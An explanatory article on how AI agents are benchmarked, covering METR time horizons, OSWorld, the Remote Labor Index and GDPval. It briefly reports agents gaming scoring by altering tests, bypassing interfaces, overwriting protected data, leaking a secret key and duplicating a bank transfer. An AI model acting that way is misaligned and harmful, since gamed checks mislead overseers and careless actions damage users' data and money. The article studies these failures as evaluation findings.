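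Timing people on tasks this long is very expensive. Paying three people $150 an hour to attempt each of 30 tasks that take 40 hours would cost METR $540,000, and more if some people failed and it had to find replacements. The alternative is to ask someone who knows the work to estimate how long it would take, as METR had already done for 26 of the 31 longest tasks in January.

Errors in such estimates affect the length of the horizons and their growth trend differently. If METR overestimated the time for every task by a factor of two, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. A forecast of when agents reach a given length would be one doubling time too early, or 3.6 months at the reported rate. If METR overestimated only the longest tasks, the newest models' horizons would be inflated most, because only those models solve many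 of these tasks, and the trend would look faster than it was. People commonly underestimate how long large projects take, so METR could equally have underestimated these tasks.

### Tasks that need judgement

The most informative part of the update may be its tests of work that no program can score. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

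Research requires both skills. A researcher has to decide which experiment is worth running before seeing any results, and recognise a bad argument without a test to expose it. An agent with a one-week time horizon on software tasks could run the experiment but still need a person to choose it.

METR had used a similar test two months earlier. METR (2026) had ten business days of access for its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 and ran five tasks. One, called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. METR wrote its summary under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

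Newsroom America also reports a result that seems to conflict with the first. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached a level in evaluation design that METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The two findings are compatible if the bar marks a competent design and METR's staff would use only a better one. In that case agents have improved at this kind of judgement too, though they have not yet produced a design METR would use. It would also help to know how often METR's own researchers reject each other's first drafts. If they reject most of them, a score of zero from a small number of designs is weaker evidence against the agents than it seems.

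The training-signal argument predicts that agents will improve first on tasks where a program can check their answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the speed-up might not extend to work that is harder to verify. METR's results are consistent with the prediction, since agents currently do worse on its judgement tasks than on tasks a program can check, but they don't show whether that gap is growing. To find out, METR would need the same judges to rate several generations of models against a fixed standard. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

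Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, called the more creative evaluations a welcome change and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. A supporter of the coworker view could accept the same results and point to the year's improvement on evaluation design. The two would disagree about how long the remaining gap will last, which cannot be determined from one round of testing.

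### Objections to the measure

Critics most often object that METR's tasks are too tidy. According to Lee, they are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, while workplace tasks depend on other tasks and other people, and their goals may change halfway through. Colleagues may also disagree about whether the finished work is good. In the invoice example, a METR-style task would supply the order, the delivery log and the manager's explanation at the start, and a program would check the final entry.

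METR accepts much of this. When it introduced the measure in 2025, it wrote that agents could not reliably handle even fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance. It also rated the longer tasks on 16 features of "messiness", including whether the surroundings change during the task and whether a mistake is irreversible. Agents did worse on messier tasks than clean ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. METR therefore replies that testing on clean tasks inflates the horizon more than it distorts the measured rate of improvement.

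That reply depends on the range of tasks tested. None of the tasks had more than half of the 16 features, and most had far fewer, so the paper could not show how fast agents improve at the messiest work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that both the level and the trend are wrong. He accuses nobody of bad faith, but thinks that testers end up choosing the most clear-cut tasks in every field because they need tasks that can be scored mechanically. He cites task lengths from inside OpenAI and Google that are shorter than METR's chart would lead one to expect, and OpenAI's are also growing more slowly.

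Part of the difference may come from whose time METR counts. Its human testers are skilled but usually new to the code. For the 2025 paper, METR gave some problems from its own software to both contractors and the people who maintained it, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. METR says that a horizon describes how long a capable newcomer would take, such as a contractor or a new hire, and that readers should compare agents with such a person. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a 16-hour task for a newcomer would take an experienced employee between about 55 minutes and 3 hours 10 minutes. This could help explain why OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 46% success on the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks, if those hours refer to staff who know the code.

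The ratio came from a few problems, and it will vary with the work. Knowing the code saves a lot of time on a small repair to a large program but hardly any on a program written from scratch. The horizon is therefore a better guide to jobs that a firm could give an outsider with written instructions than to jobs that depend on years of experience at the firm.

Cheating can also inflate a horizon. An agent may satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, for example by changing the test that its code is supposed to pass. When METR detects cheating, it counts the attempt as a failure. In the January revision it also removed 15 tasks and altered 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, or because the scoring contained errors or was too easy for agents to exploit. Undetected cheating distorts the horizon most at the top of the range. In the invented example, a single false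 success on a four-hour task would raise agent B's horizon from nine hours to 19.

The shortage of long tasks makes the newest estimates imprecise, but METR can reduce that shortage with more money and time. The lack of messy work is a more serious objection and harder to fix, because the method needs a clear line between success and failure, and messy jobs often do not have one.

### Measuring in dollars

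METR has tried a measure that avoids the need for a clear line. Its "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same amount of improvement. Agents tend to achieve more on small budgets, and people achieve more on large ones. The measure counts partial progress and includes the cost of the agent and of the computers used for experiments, which a time horizon leaves out.

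For a first trial, METR chose the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes through 82 recorded improvements. METR calculated that a further 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It based this on interviews with two leading contributors and on a model's estimates of the effort behind each improvement.

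Six models then started from an advanced version of the program, each with up to $10,000 to spend per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and their apparent gains were noise. GPT-5.5 made the program about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At the estimated human rate, spending $10,000 would have made it about 4% faster. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

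The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the program, though many were not very original. METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain. Experts had also worked on the contest for nearly two years already, which left few easy gains. The contributors said that most of their hours had gone into ideas that failed. A task with a known solution involves much less of this work, so an agent's time horizon on such tasks may be a poor guide to how far it would get on an unsolved problem.

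## Tests of operating computers

METR's time-horizon tasks are mostly software work, which an agent can do by writing code and running commands. Much other work happens in programs built for people, like the accounting program in the invoice example. The same models score very differently across tests of operating such programs, depending on how the agent accesses the software, how long the work is and whether unfinished work earns credit.

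### How an agent reaches a program

The most general way for an agent to operate a computer is computer use, in which the model reads a screenshot, writes a mouse or keyboard action and receives a new screenshot. This works with nearly anything that appears on a screen, but it is slow and imprecise. The agent can click the button next to the intended one, and it sees nothing between screenshots. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) describes a travel site with a pop-up that keeps moving. The agent located the close button correctly, but the button had moved by the time the click arrived.

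An agent can also read a structured description of the window. Desktop programs supply an accessibility tree, originally meant for screen readers and similar aids, which lists each control with its role, name, value and possible operations. Web pages have a similar structure called the document object model. With either, the agent can ask for the field named "Amount" instead of estimating its coordinates. However, the description contains only what the program's makers put into it. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that custom-drawn content may be missing, and that items in a long list may be absent until they appear on the screen. The system may also confirm that it pressed a button without confirming that the press had any effect.

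With the command line, the agent works without using the application's window, writing commands or short programs that act directly on files and data. This is by far the quickest way to change 400 records, but it risks breaking rules that are visible only in the application. In a purchase-order workflow described by XLANG Lab, GPT-5.5 edited the code underlying a spreadsheet and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases as new rows. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one approval.

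A programmatic connection offers a program's functions, such as "create invoice", as tools that the agent can call. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for these connections, which lets a developer use the same connection with many harnesses. Calls are fast and exact, and a firm can leave out any function it does not want the agent to use. But someone has to build and maintain the connection, and the agent can use only the functions it includes. The other methods can also work through MCP. For example, *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) combines screen actions sent through an MCP server with shell commands.

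Wang and colleagues gave agents code, accessibility tools and screen control together, then removed one at a time. On OSWorld, a set of short desktop tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 65.6% with all three. It scored 2.8 points lower without the accessibility tools and about the same without screen control, though it then needed 12% more steps. Given the same tools, GPT-5.4 used the accessibility tools for 80% of its desktop calls, while Claude Opus 5.5 used screen control for 94%.

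Mixing methods creates a risk, because an accessibility action can open a dialog over the spot that the agent chose from an earlier screenshot. Wang and colleagues' software therefore compares the current window layout with that screenshot before each click, and blocks the click if the layout has changed.

### A spreadsheet task, action by action

Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Omni*, tested agents that could see only screenshots. One of their Mac tasks involves filling in the grand totals of an inventory spreadsheet, in cells B7 and D7, and saving the file. An invented run of a simplified version, with the items in rows 2 to 6, might go like this:

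1. The harness sends the model the instruction and a screenshot of the open spreadsheet. The model writes a short comment and a line of code that clicks on cell B7. The harness runs the code, waits for the screen to settle and takes a new screenshot.
2. The screenshot shows B7 selected. The model types =SUM(B2:B6) and presses Enter.
3. The model tries to click D7, but the next screenshot shows D6 selected. It clicks again, slightly lower.
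4. It types =SUM(D2:D6), presses Enter and checks both totals in the next screenshot.
5. It presses the keys for saving. A dialog asks which file format to use.
6. It clicks the button that keeps the current format, sees the dialog close and reports that it is done. A separate program then opens the saved file and checks the cells.

If the model had stopped at step 5, the run would have failed because both totals would have been on the screen but not in the file. Shen and colleagues call this a persistence error, one of the most common kinds they found. Longer tasks add a memory problem, because the model receives only the current screenshot and its three most recent steps.

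With accessibility tools, the agent could fill both cells, save and wait for the dialog in a single call. From the command line, it could write the totals into the file with a few lines of code, without clicking. But the spreadsheet program would still have the old version open, and saving that version later could erase the totals.

### OSWorld and longer versions of its tasks

OSWorld was released in 2024 with 369 tasks on an Ubuntu Linux desktop. A program inspects the machine after each attempt to decide whether the agent succeeded. In the original study, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model completed 12.24%, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026). On OSWorld-Verified, a later version with corrected tasks and scoring, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.5%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%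 and the best system at 90.2%. The agents' lead over people is uncertain because the human figure comes from the earlier version. Strong agents now fail few of the tasks, which makes it harder to tell them apart with this test.

The median OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes, and few tasks involve more than two programs. Tasks in *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) average 9.2 subgoals, each of which depends on earlier ones. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. It sometimes took more than 50 irrelevant steps after finishing every subgoal.

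The drop was much larger in *ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which joined existing OSWorld tasks into 347 chains of two to four. The researchers first compared what each task reads, writes and deletes, to exclude chains in which one task would make a later one impossible. They then used a model to filter out chains that no single user would plausibly attempt in one session. They kept the original checks and counted a chain as complete only if every task in it passed. Agents received the tasks either all at once or one at a time, with the same total number of steps.

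None of the four agents completed more than 31% of the chains. Three did better when they received the tasks one at a time, but they tended to make fragmented progress or disengage in later turns. When they received all the tasks at once, they got exact details of the files wrong more often.

Compounding explains part of the result. If failures were independent, an agent that passes 80% of single tasks, about the level of the best models tested, would complete 64% of two-task chains, 51% of three-task chains and 41% of four-task chains. The observed rate of 31% is lower than all three. Some of the shortfall may come from which tasks were chosen, since the chains use only about half of OSWorld's tasks and the 80% figure covers all of them.

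### OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, has 108 workflows, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. XLANG Lab built its own versions of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat, and filled them with consistent records for an invented user. Messages can arrive while the agent is working and change what it should do. In some workflows, a model plays the user and answers the agent's questions, but only from a fixed set of facts.

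One workflow is an expense claim. The agent has to read the policy, collect receipts from email, match them with bank charges and find the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email then changes the claim, and the agent has to ask the user about an inconsistency in the documents.

About 90% of the workflows came from a small group of trained annotators, who learned each field from tutorials, documentation and practice with the software. Only a few came from interviews with practitioners. The workflows therefore resemble professional work but are not a representative sample of it.

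The workflows have an average of about 27 checkpoints each. The partial score is the average share of the points that an agent earns on each workflow, and full completion is the share of workflows on which it earns all the points. Claude Opus 4.8, the best agent at release, had a partial score of 54.8% but fully completed only 20.6% of the workflows. It therefore earned an average of 43% of the points on the workflows it didn't complete, so most of those were not close to complete.

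Long workflows were the hardest. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes, and no model in that comparison completed any that take more than 163 minutes. Even the result for short workflows is far below what METR's time horizons for software tasks would suggest, which is consistent with METR's finding that horizons are much shorter for visual computer use.

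The time a person needs for a workflow is a poor guide to how hard it is for agents here, especially when the workflow is short. Among workflows that take a person less than half an hour, 11% were easy for agents (an average partial score above 0.7) and 44% were hard (below 0.3). An agent that works from occasional screenshots can't reliably close a moving pop-up or check an edited video, though a person can do both with little effort. These percentages come from a small group, since fewer than a third of the workflows take under an hour.

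XLANG Lab found that agents failed by losing track of requirements, missing messages that arrived during the work, guessing when they should have asked the user, and submitting results without checking them. They rarely failed because they could not click or write code. They spent less than 7% of their activity recovering from and repairing errors, which helps explain why errors compound in this kind of work.

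Agents also took shortcuts that a firm might not accept. In 216 runs, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface on about a third of the tasks. In another case, an agent published a software project along with a secret access key that someone had left in one of the project's files.

### Partial scores and newer results

At Astra's launch, OpenAI reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 65.7% for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a partial score, so it is comparable to the June figure of 54.8%, not 20.6%. Wang and colleagues mark it as a result on an offline subset and leave it out of their ranking. According to *RSIAgent* (2026), that subset of the August release contains 82 of the 108 tasks. OpenAI obtained the score in its own latency simulations, in which Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task.

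On the full set, Astra completed about a third of the workflows. The first three rows below are XLANG Lab's results for the June release. The other rows are for the August release and come from the comparison by Wang and colleagues, who ran the tests for the last two themselves.

| Agent | Full completion | Partial score | Cost per workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
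| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | $14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | $28 |
| GPT-6 Astra, mixed methods | 32.4% | 72.4% | $10 |
| Claude Opus 5, mixed methods | 35.2% | 72.1% | $23 |

Anthropic has reported a higher figure for Claude Fable 5.1, which fully completed 41.7% of tasks and had a partial score of 77.9%. Steel, a company that keeps a public leaderboard, warns that this run used modified tasks and grading. Less publicized models score well below this. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports 21.2% full completion for its largest model, about the same as the best agent's score in June.

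Cost has fallen faster than the completion rate has risen. Dividing the cost per attempt by the completion rate gives about $350 per completed workflow for Claude Opus 4.8 and $31 for Astra with mixed methods. A firm would also have to pay someone to check which third of Astra's attempts were correct, and that could easily cost more than the agent.

Epoch AI charts only full completion, which is the better guide to unsupervised work because an expense claim with one wrong account code may still be rejected. If a person is going to finish the job, the partial score is a better measure of how much the agent has contributed. It is still rough, because a missed checkpoint may take a minute to fix or may mean starting again.

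### More programs and other platforms

In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) automated the writing of tests. Their system generated 1,000 tasks for 33 desktop applications, along with programs that check the results in saved files, databases and the applications' internal state. Each task has about seven checks on average, and an agent's reward is the share it passes.

GPT-5.4 fully completed 68.3% of the tasks and earned an average reward of 88.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fully completed nearly as many, 64.4%, but its average reward was much lower, at 76.6%. On the tasks they failed, GPT-5.4 still passed about 63% of the checks and Sonnet about 34%, so GPT-5.4's failures might take less work to repair.

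Smaller open models did much worse on OpenComputer than on OSWorld-Verified. GUI-OWL-1.5-8B scored 52.3% on OSWorld-Verified but fully completed only 5.7% of OpenComputer's tasks. The models' developers may have trained them heavily on tasks like OSWorld's, but OpenComputer's tasks could also be harder for small models.

Agents can also be much better on one operating system than another. OS-Omni has 48 tasks on each of six platforms and another 12 that combine a desktop with an Android phone. Human testers who had basic software skills and had not seen the tasks took an average of 3 minutes 21 seconds per task, so these tasks are much shorter than OSWorld 2.0's. Shen and colleagues give no partial credit.

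| Platform | People | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% | 95.8% |
| Web | 76.9% | 70.8% | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| Android | 72.6% | 81.3% | 77.1% | 66.7% |
| Windows | 78.4% | 62.5% | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| macOS | 79.8% | 54.2% | 50.0% | 39.6% |
| iOS | 75.2% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 18.8% |
| Desktop and phone | 83.3% | 83.3% | 58.3% | 50.0% |

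All three agents beat people on Linux, but even the best was 25.6 points behind on macOS and 33.5 behind on iOS. Averaged over the seven rows, people scored 77.3% and Claude Opus 5.5, the best agent, 68.5%. People's scores varied little between platforms, and the researchers had adjusted the tasks to need similar numbers of steps, so the Apple tasks probably weren't harder. The agents may have had less practice on Apple's systems, because developers can run thousands of copies of Linux cheaply, whereas the macOS and iOS tasks require Apple hardware. If so, more training could close much of the gap. Even so, a high score on Linux may not predict how well an agent will perform on a firm's own computers.

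Some failures were worse than leaving the job undone. In a simulated bank, an agent submitted the same transfer twice. In a travel program, another agent made five confirmed bookings, but one was a duplicate and one requested trip was never booked. A checklist that gave credit for each correct booking could award it four points out of five, although the customer would have to cancel the duplicate and book the missing trip.

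### Errors in scoring

The programs that score these tests make mistakes too. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two models reviewed every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. It concluded that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong (95% interval 10.4–22.0%).

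In about two-thirds of the wrong verdicts, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected the result. For example, one checker rejected a correct list of five book recommendations. In the other third, the task was broken. One OSWorld task involved the computer's battery percentage, but the virtual machine had no battery. The error rate ranged from zero in 24 runs on WorkArena, which checks database records, to 21.7% on WebArena, which often compares answers with a stored text. On OSWorld it was 17.5%. At that rate, correcting the verdicts would raise Claude Opus 4.8's score of 83.5% by about three points.

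The share of failures that are wrongly scored probably grows as agents improve. If 3% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible to pass, they account for 5% of the failures of an agent that scores 40%, but 30% of the failures of one that scores 90%. Differences between the leading agents on OSWorld-Verified may therefore partly reflect faults in the test. Dong and colleagues did not examine runs scored as successes, so their audit cannot show whether scores are too low overall. False successes also occur. In an example from XLANG Lab, the task is to find the shortest walking route, and a checker that looked only at the stops would accept a driving route.

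Many tasks have too many acceptable results for a fixed check, so developers increasingly use models to judge the results. In *AGENTHORIZON*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) tested how well models judge recordings of people using computers. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Swapping the instructions within a pair matched each instruction with a competent recording of the wrong task. In one example, the instruction called for a logo with a triangle, but the recording showed someone drawing a pentagon, recolouring it and exporting the file.

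GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness was the best judge on the harder part of the set. It accepted 71.8% of the valid recordings and rejected 90.0% of the failed ones, which gives a balanced accuracy (the average of the two rates) of 80.9%. Qwen 3.6 27B, judging from the screenshots without tools, accepted 93.8% of the valid recordings but rejected only 61.5% of the failed ones.

The choice of judge could greatly change an agent's reported score. If an agent completes 30% of its tasks and the judges have these error rates, it would score about 29% with GPT-5.5 as judge and about 55% with Qwen. GPT-5.5's figure would be close to the true rate only because its wrong passes and wrong fails nearly cancel, and about a quarter of the runs it passed would be failures. The harder recordings are an extreme case because Lù and colleagues chose ones that three other models often misjudged. On the easier recordings,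 GPT-5.5 reached 92.6% and Qwen 96.0%.

Benchmark designers can limit the problem by using models as judges only where a program can't check the result. In OSWorld 2.0, model judgements account for 11.5% of the total score and at most half of the score on any one task. Wei and colleagues found that OpenComputer's checking programs agreed with people more closely than a model judge did, especially when success depended on details that screenshots don't show.

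## Tests on paid and professional work

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released TheAgentCompany, an early attempt to test agents on something like a job, in December 2024. It simulated a small software company with a code repository, shared files and a chat program where agents could ask simulated colleagues questions. The best agent at release, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 24% of the 175 tasks. But nobody had paid for the work, and programs and models scored it. Work that passes an automatic check may still not be good enough for a client to buy, so later tests use projects that clients have bought or ask professionals to judge the results. Scores for the same model can differ by a factor of almost 30 across these later tests.

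### The Remote Labor Index

The test closest to a real market comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, mostly by paying freelancers on Upwork for samples of finished work. Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the deliverable the professional produced. In two examples from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, one client wants a 60-second animated advertisement to fit a recorded voiceover, and another wants a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom.

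The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. The whole set is worth $143,991.

Three evaluators compare the agent's deliverable with the professional's. They decide by majority vote whether it satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's does, and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a deliverable could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

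The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but two evaluators who each passed 3% of deliverables at random would also agree about 94% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. The study's evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each comparison, long enough to notice a missing video but perhaps not a subtle fault in a 3D model. However, Mazeika and colleagues audited every deliverable that the evaluators passed. They expect agreement to fall as agents' work becomes more complex.

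### From six projects to 38

In October 2025 the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, succeeded on six projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. They were worth $1,720 in total, or 1.2% of the value of the set, so Manus succeeded mainly on cheap projects. Across all the agents tested, the successes were mostly sound effects, audio mixing, logos, written reports and interactive charts. Among the deliverables that evaluators reviewed, 45.6% were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete (one agent delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes) and 17.6% had corrupted or unusable files. Some deliverables had more than one of these problems.

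The rates below come from the leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The number of projects follows from each rate.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus 1.0 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in Claude Cowork | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The first figure published for Fable 5 was slightly higher, at 16.1%, and appeared in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* in July 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators could judge only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. A rate of 16.1% on 218 projects means 35 successes. Depending on the results of the 22 missing projects, the rate on all 240 could have been anywhere from 14.6%, still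 far above Opus 4.8's, to 23.8%. The current 15.8% matches 38 successes in 240, so the evaluators probably judged the missing projects after access returned and passed three of them.

Chance adds about as much uncertainty as the missing projects did. If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, the 95% interval would run from about 12% to 21% for Fable 5 and from about 1% to 5% for Manus. Chance therefore cannot explain the rise since October 2025, though it could easily explain the five-project gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

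Scale Labs lists no results for models newer than Fable 5, so GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 might do better than any model in the table.

### Better tools and a larger budget

Some of the improvement came from changes to the test's conditions. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. They also couldn't use Photoshop or other standard programs that don't run on Linux. Scale Labs reports that the original spending limit was $30 per task.

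The Center for AI Safety ran the three newest models in Claude Code and Codex, the harnesses programmers use, and added a tool for operating the screen. The agents had more than 30 professional applications, a powerful graphics processor when a project needed one, and up to 24 hours. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because Anthropic charges more for it. A separate critic agent opened each deliverable, compared it with the brief and sent it back for revision until it approved the work or the money ran out. Agents usually overrate their own output, and the Center for AI Safety found that the critic improved results.

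Nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the models and how much from the new test conditions without running an older model under those conditions, but two comparisons help. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety had already extended the time limit and installed more software before they tested Opus 4.5, which still scored only 3.75%. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 used the same harness, and their budgets differed mainly to allow for the difference in price, so most of the gap between 8.3% and 15.8% probably reflects the model. The gap may understate the difference between the two models because, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code passed some Fable 5 prompts about security, biology, chemistry and AI engineering to Opus 4.8, though few freelance design projects would have triggered this.

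If Fable 5 spent its full $150 budget on every project, each accepted deliverable would cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for a professional's. Actual spending was lower, because the budget was set so that most projects would finish within it. A client could also save money by giving the agent only the kinds of project it usually completes, but someone would have to work out which kinds those are and check the results.

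### AI judges and impressive surfaces

Because human evaluation is slow and expensive, the Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge, which opened both deliverables in the relevant applications and decided whether a client would accept the agent's version. The researchers adjusted its threshold until it passed about 3% of the work of four earlier agents, close to the 3.3% passed by human evaluators. On models not used to set the threshold, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, whereas human evaluators had passed 6.25% and 8.33%.

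Even if the judge recognised every real success, it must also have passed about one in eight of GPT-5.5's failures and one in nine of Opus 4.8's. It could reject nearly all of the earlier agents' work and be right, but the newer models' failures look better. When asked for images of the redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect its geometry to discover this, and operating 3D software is one of the things agents do worst.

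The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a developer choose between two versions of an agent, but a client who relied on it to decide which work to accept would pay for a lot of bad deliverables.

### Long projects were not harder

The Center for AI Safety grouped the Remote Labor Index's projects by the hours that the professionals had reported, and found that agents' success rates stayed level or rose slightly as projects got longer. METR's time horizons, by contrast, are based on the observation that agents fail more often at tasks that take people longer. Current agents fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game, but finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours.

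The pattern is uncertain because there are few successes to divide among the groups. Freelancers' estimates of their hours are also less reliable than METR's timings. Still, a 16-hour horizon on software tasks gives a client almost no guidance on whether an agent can make a two-hour animation. The kind of work matters more than its length here, as Epoch AI found when it compared horizons across types of task.

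### GDPval

Models score much higher on OpenAI's GDPval, released in 2025. GPT-5.2 equalled or beat human professionals on 71% of GDPval tasks at the highest effort setting, but scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index at medium effort.

OpenAI chose 44 occupations with a lot of digital work from the nine industries that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Professionals wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all, and 220 of them are public. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a quotation from a price list and international standards. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, and the result is usually a document, spreadsheet or presentation. Experts compare the model's file with a professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie.

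The headline score adds wins and ties. GPT-5.2 Pro, the best model when Brand and Burnham wrote in February 2026, won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%, for a score of 74%. Because ties count in full, a model equal to professionals would score above 50%. If it tied 14% of the time, it would win 43% and score 57%. With the 21% of ties that GPT-5.2 recorded at its highest setting, it would score about 60%. GPT-5.2 Pro was therefore about 17 points above equality with professionals and GPT-5.2 about 10, although their scores were 24 and 21 points above 50%.

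Counting ties as successes cannot explain the gap between the two tests, because the Remote Labor Index does so too. Supplied context cannot explain it either, because both tests give the agent everything it needs. That is reasonable for a freelance commission but unusual in an office, where workers have to find things like the current price list themselves. APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and legal tasks from the company Mercor, adds duplicate files and documents from unrelated projects. The best model scored 30% on it in February, though the tasks take people only about two hours. But Mercor also used models to make the tasks harder, so the low score does not show how much the extra files matter.

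Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of tasks. More than half of GDPval's tasks rely on web research, and the work produced is mainly text and office files, which language models handle well. Brand and Burnham also found that about 5% of the tasks are set at a time that has since passed, such as a forecast for a half-year whose results are now online. The Remote Labor Index has the opposite bias. It includes only work that evaluators can inspect in a web viewer, so it has a lot of animation, design and 3D modelling and no back-end programming. Neither benchmark is a fair sample of all computer work, though GDPval is more informative for accountants and the Remote Labor Index for animators.

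GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also judge work by different standards. GDPval experts compare the agent's work with a professional's, so they may prefer an agent's report to a professional's mediocre one even if a client would send both back. Remote Labor Index evaluators reject any work that a reasonable client would not accept.

Artificial Analysis runs its own adaptation of GDPval, called GDPval-AA v2. It ranks models against one another using Elo ratings, as in chess, and doesn't measure how they compare with professionals. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which on the usual Elo scale means Astra would win about 44% of their comparisons. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Claude Opus 5, so the newer model may have scored lower than Sol because it stopped sooner.

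### The case against average scores

Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, argue that tests like GDPval exaggerate what models can do. Test questions may leak into training data. A model that succeeds at a task once may fail it the next time. And a win rate counts a clumsy paragraph and a ruinous miscalculation equally as losses.

Perrett and colleagues measured the last two problems using a 2016 statistics competition. Each entrant had written one program, without seeing the data, to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 simulated datasets. The researchers gave the same instructions to ChatGPT Codex 5.2, an OpenAI model for programming, 20 times. Three of its programs did not run. Eight of the others did about as well as the middle of the original field, and none matched the best entries. Five made extreme errors, including two that were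 wrong by more than 100 billion standard deviations, on a scale where an effect of 0.8 is considered large.

The test supports the complaint about variation more than the complaint about GDPval. An agent that could run its program on sample data would catch the three crashes, and any statistician would recognize an effect of 100 billion standard deviations as an error. A program that gives a wrong but plausible answer is more dangerous. The human entrants were specialists who chose to compete, so they are a fair comparison for testing OpenAI's claim to offer PhD-level expertise, which Perrett and colleagues wanted to examine, but they do not represent the ordinary professionals in GDPval well. Each human team entered only one program, so the experiment cannot show how much one expert's results would vary over 20 attempts.

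Brand and Burnham expect progress on GDPval to go along with real usefulness in models that help with isolated tasks, as coding agents do for programmers. They would not take even a perfect score as evidence that agents could replace an occupation. On this reading, the criticism applies more to what people infer from GDPval than to the test itself. But the point about severe errors still holds, because someone who delegates a task needs to know how bad the failures are as well as how common.

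### Epoch AI's own work

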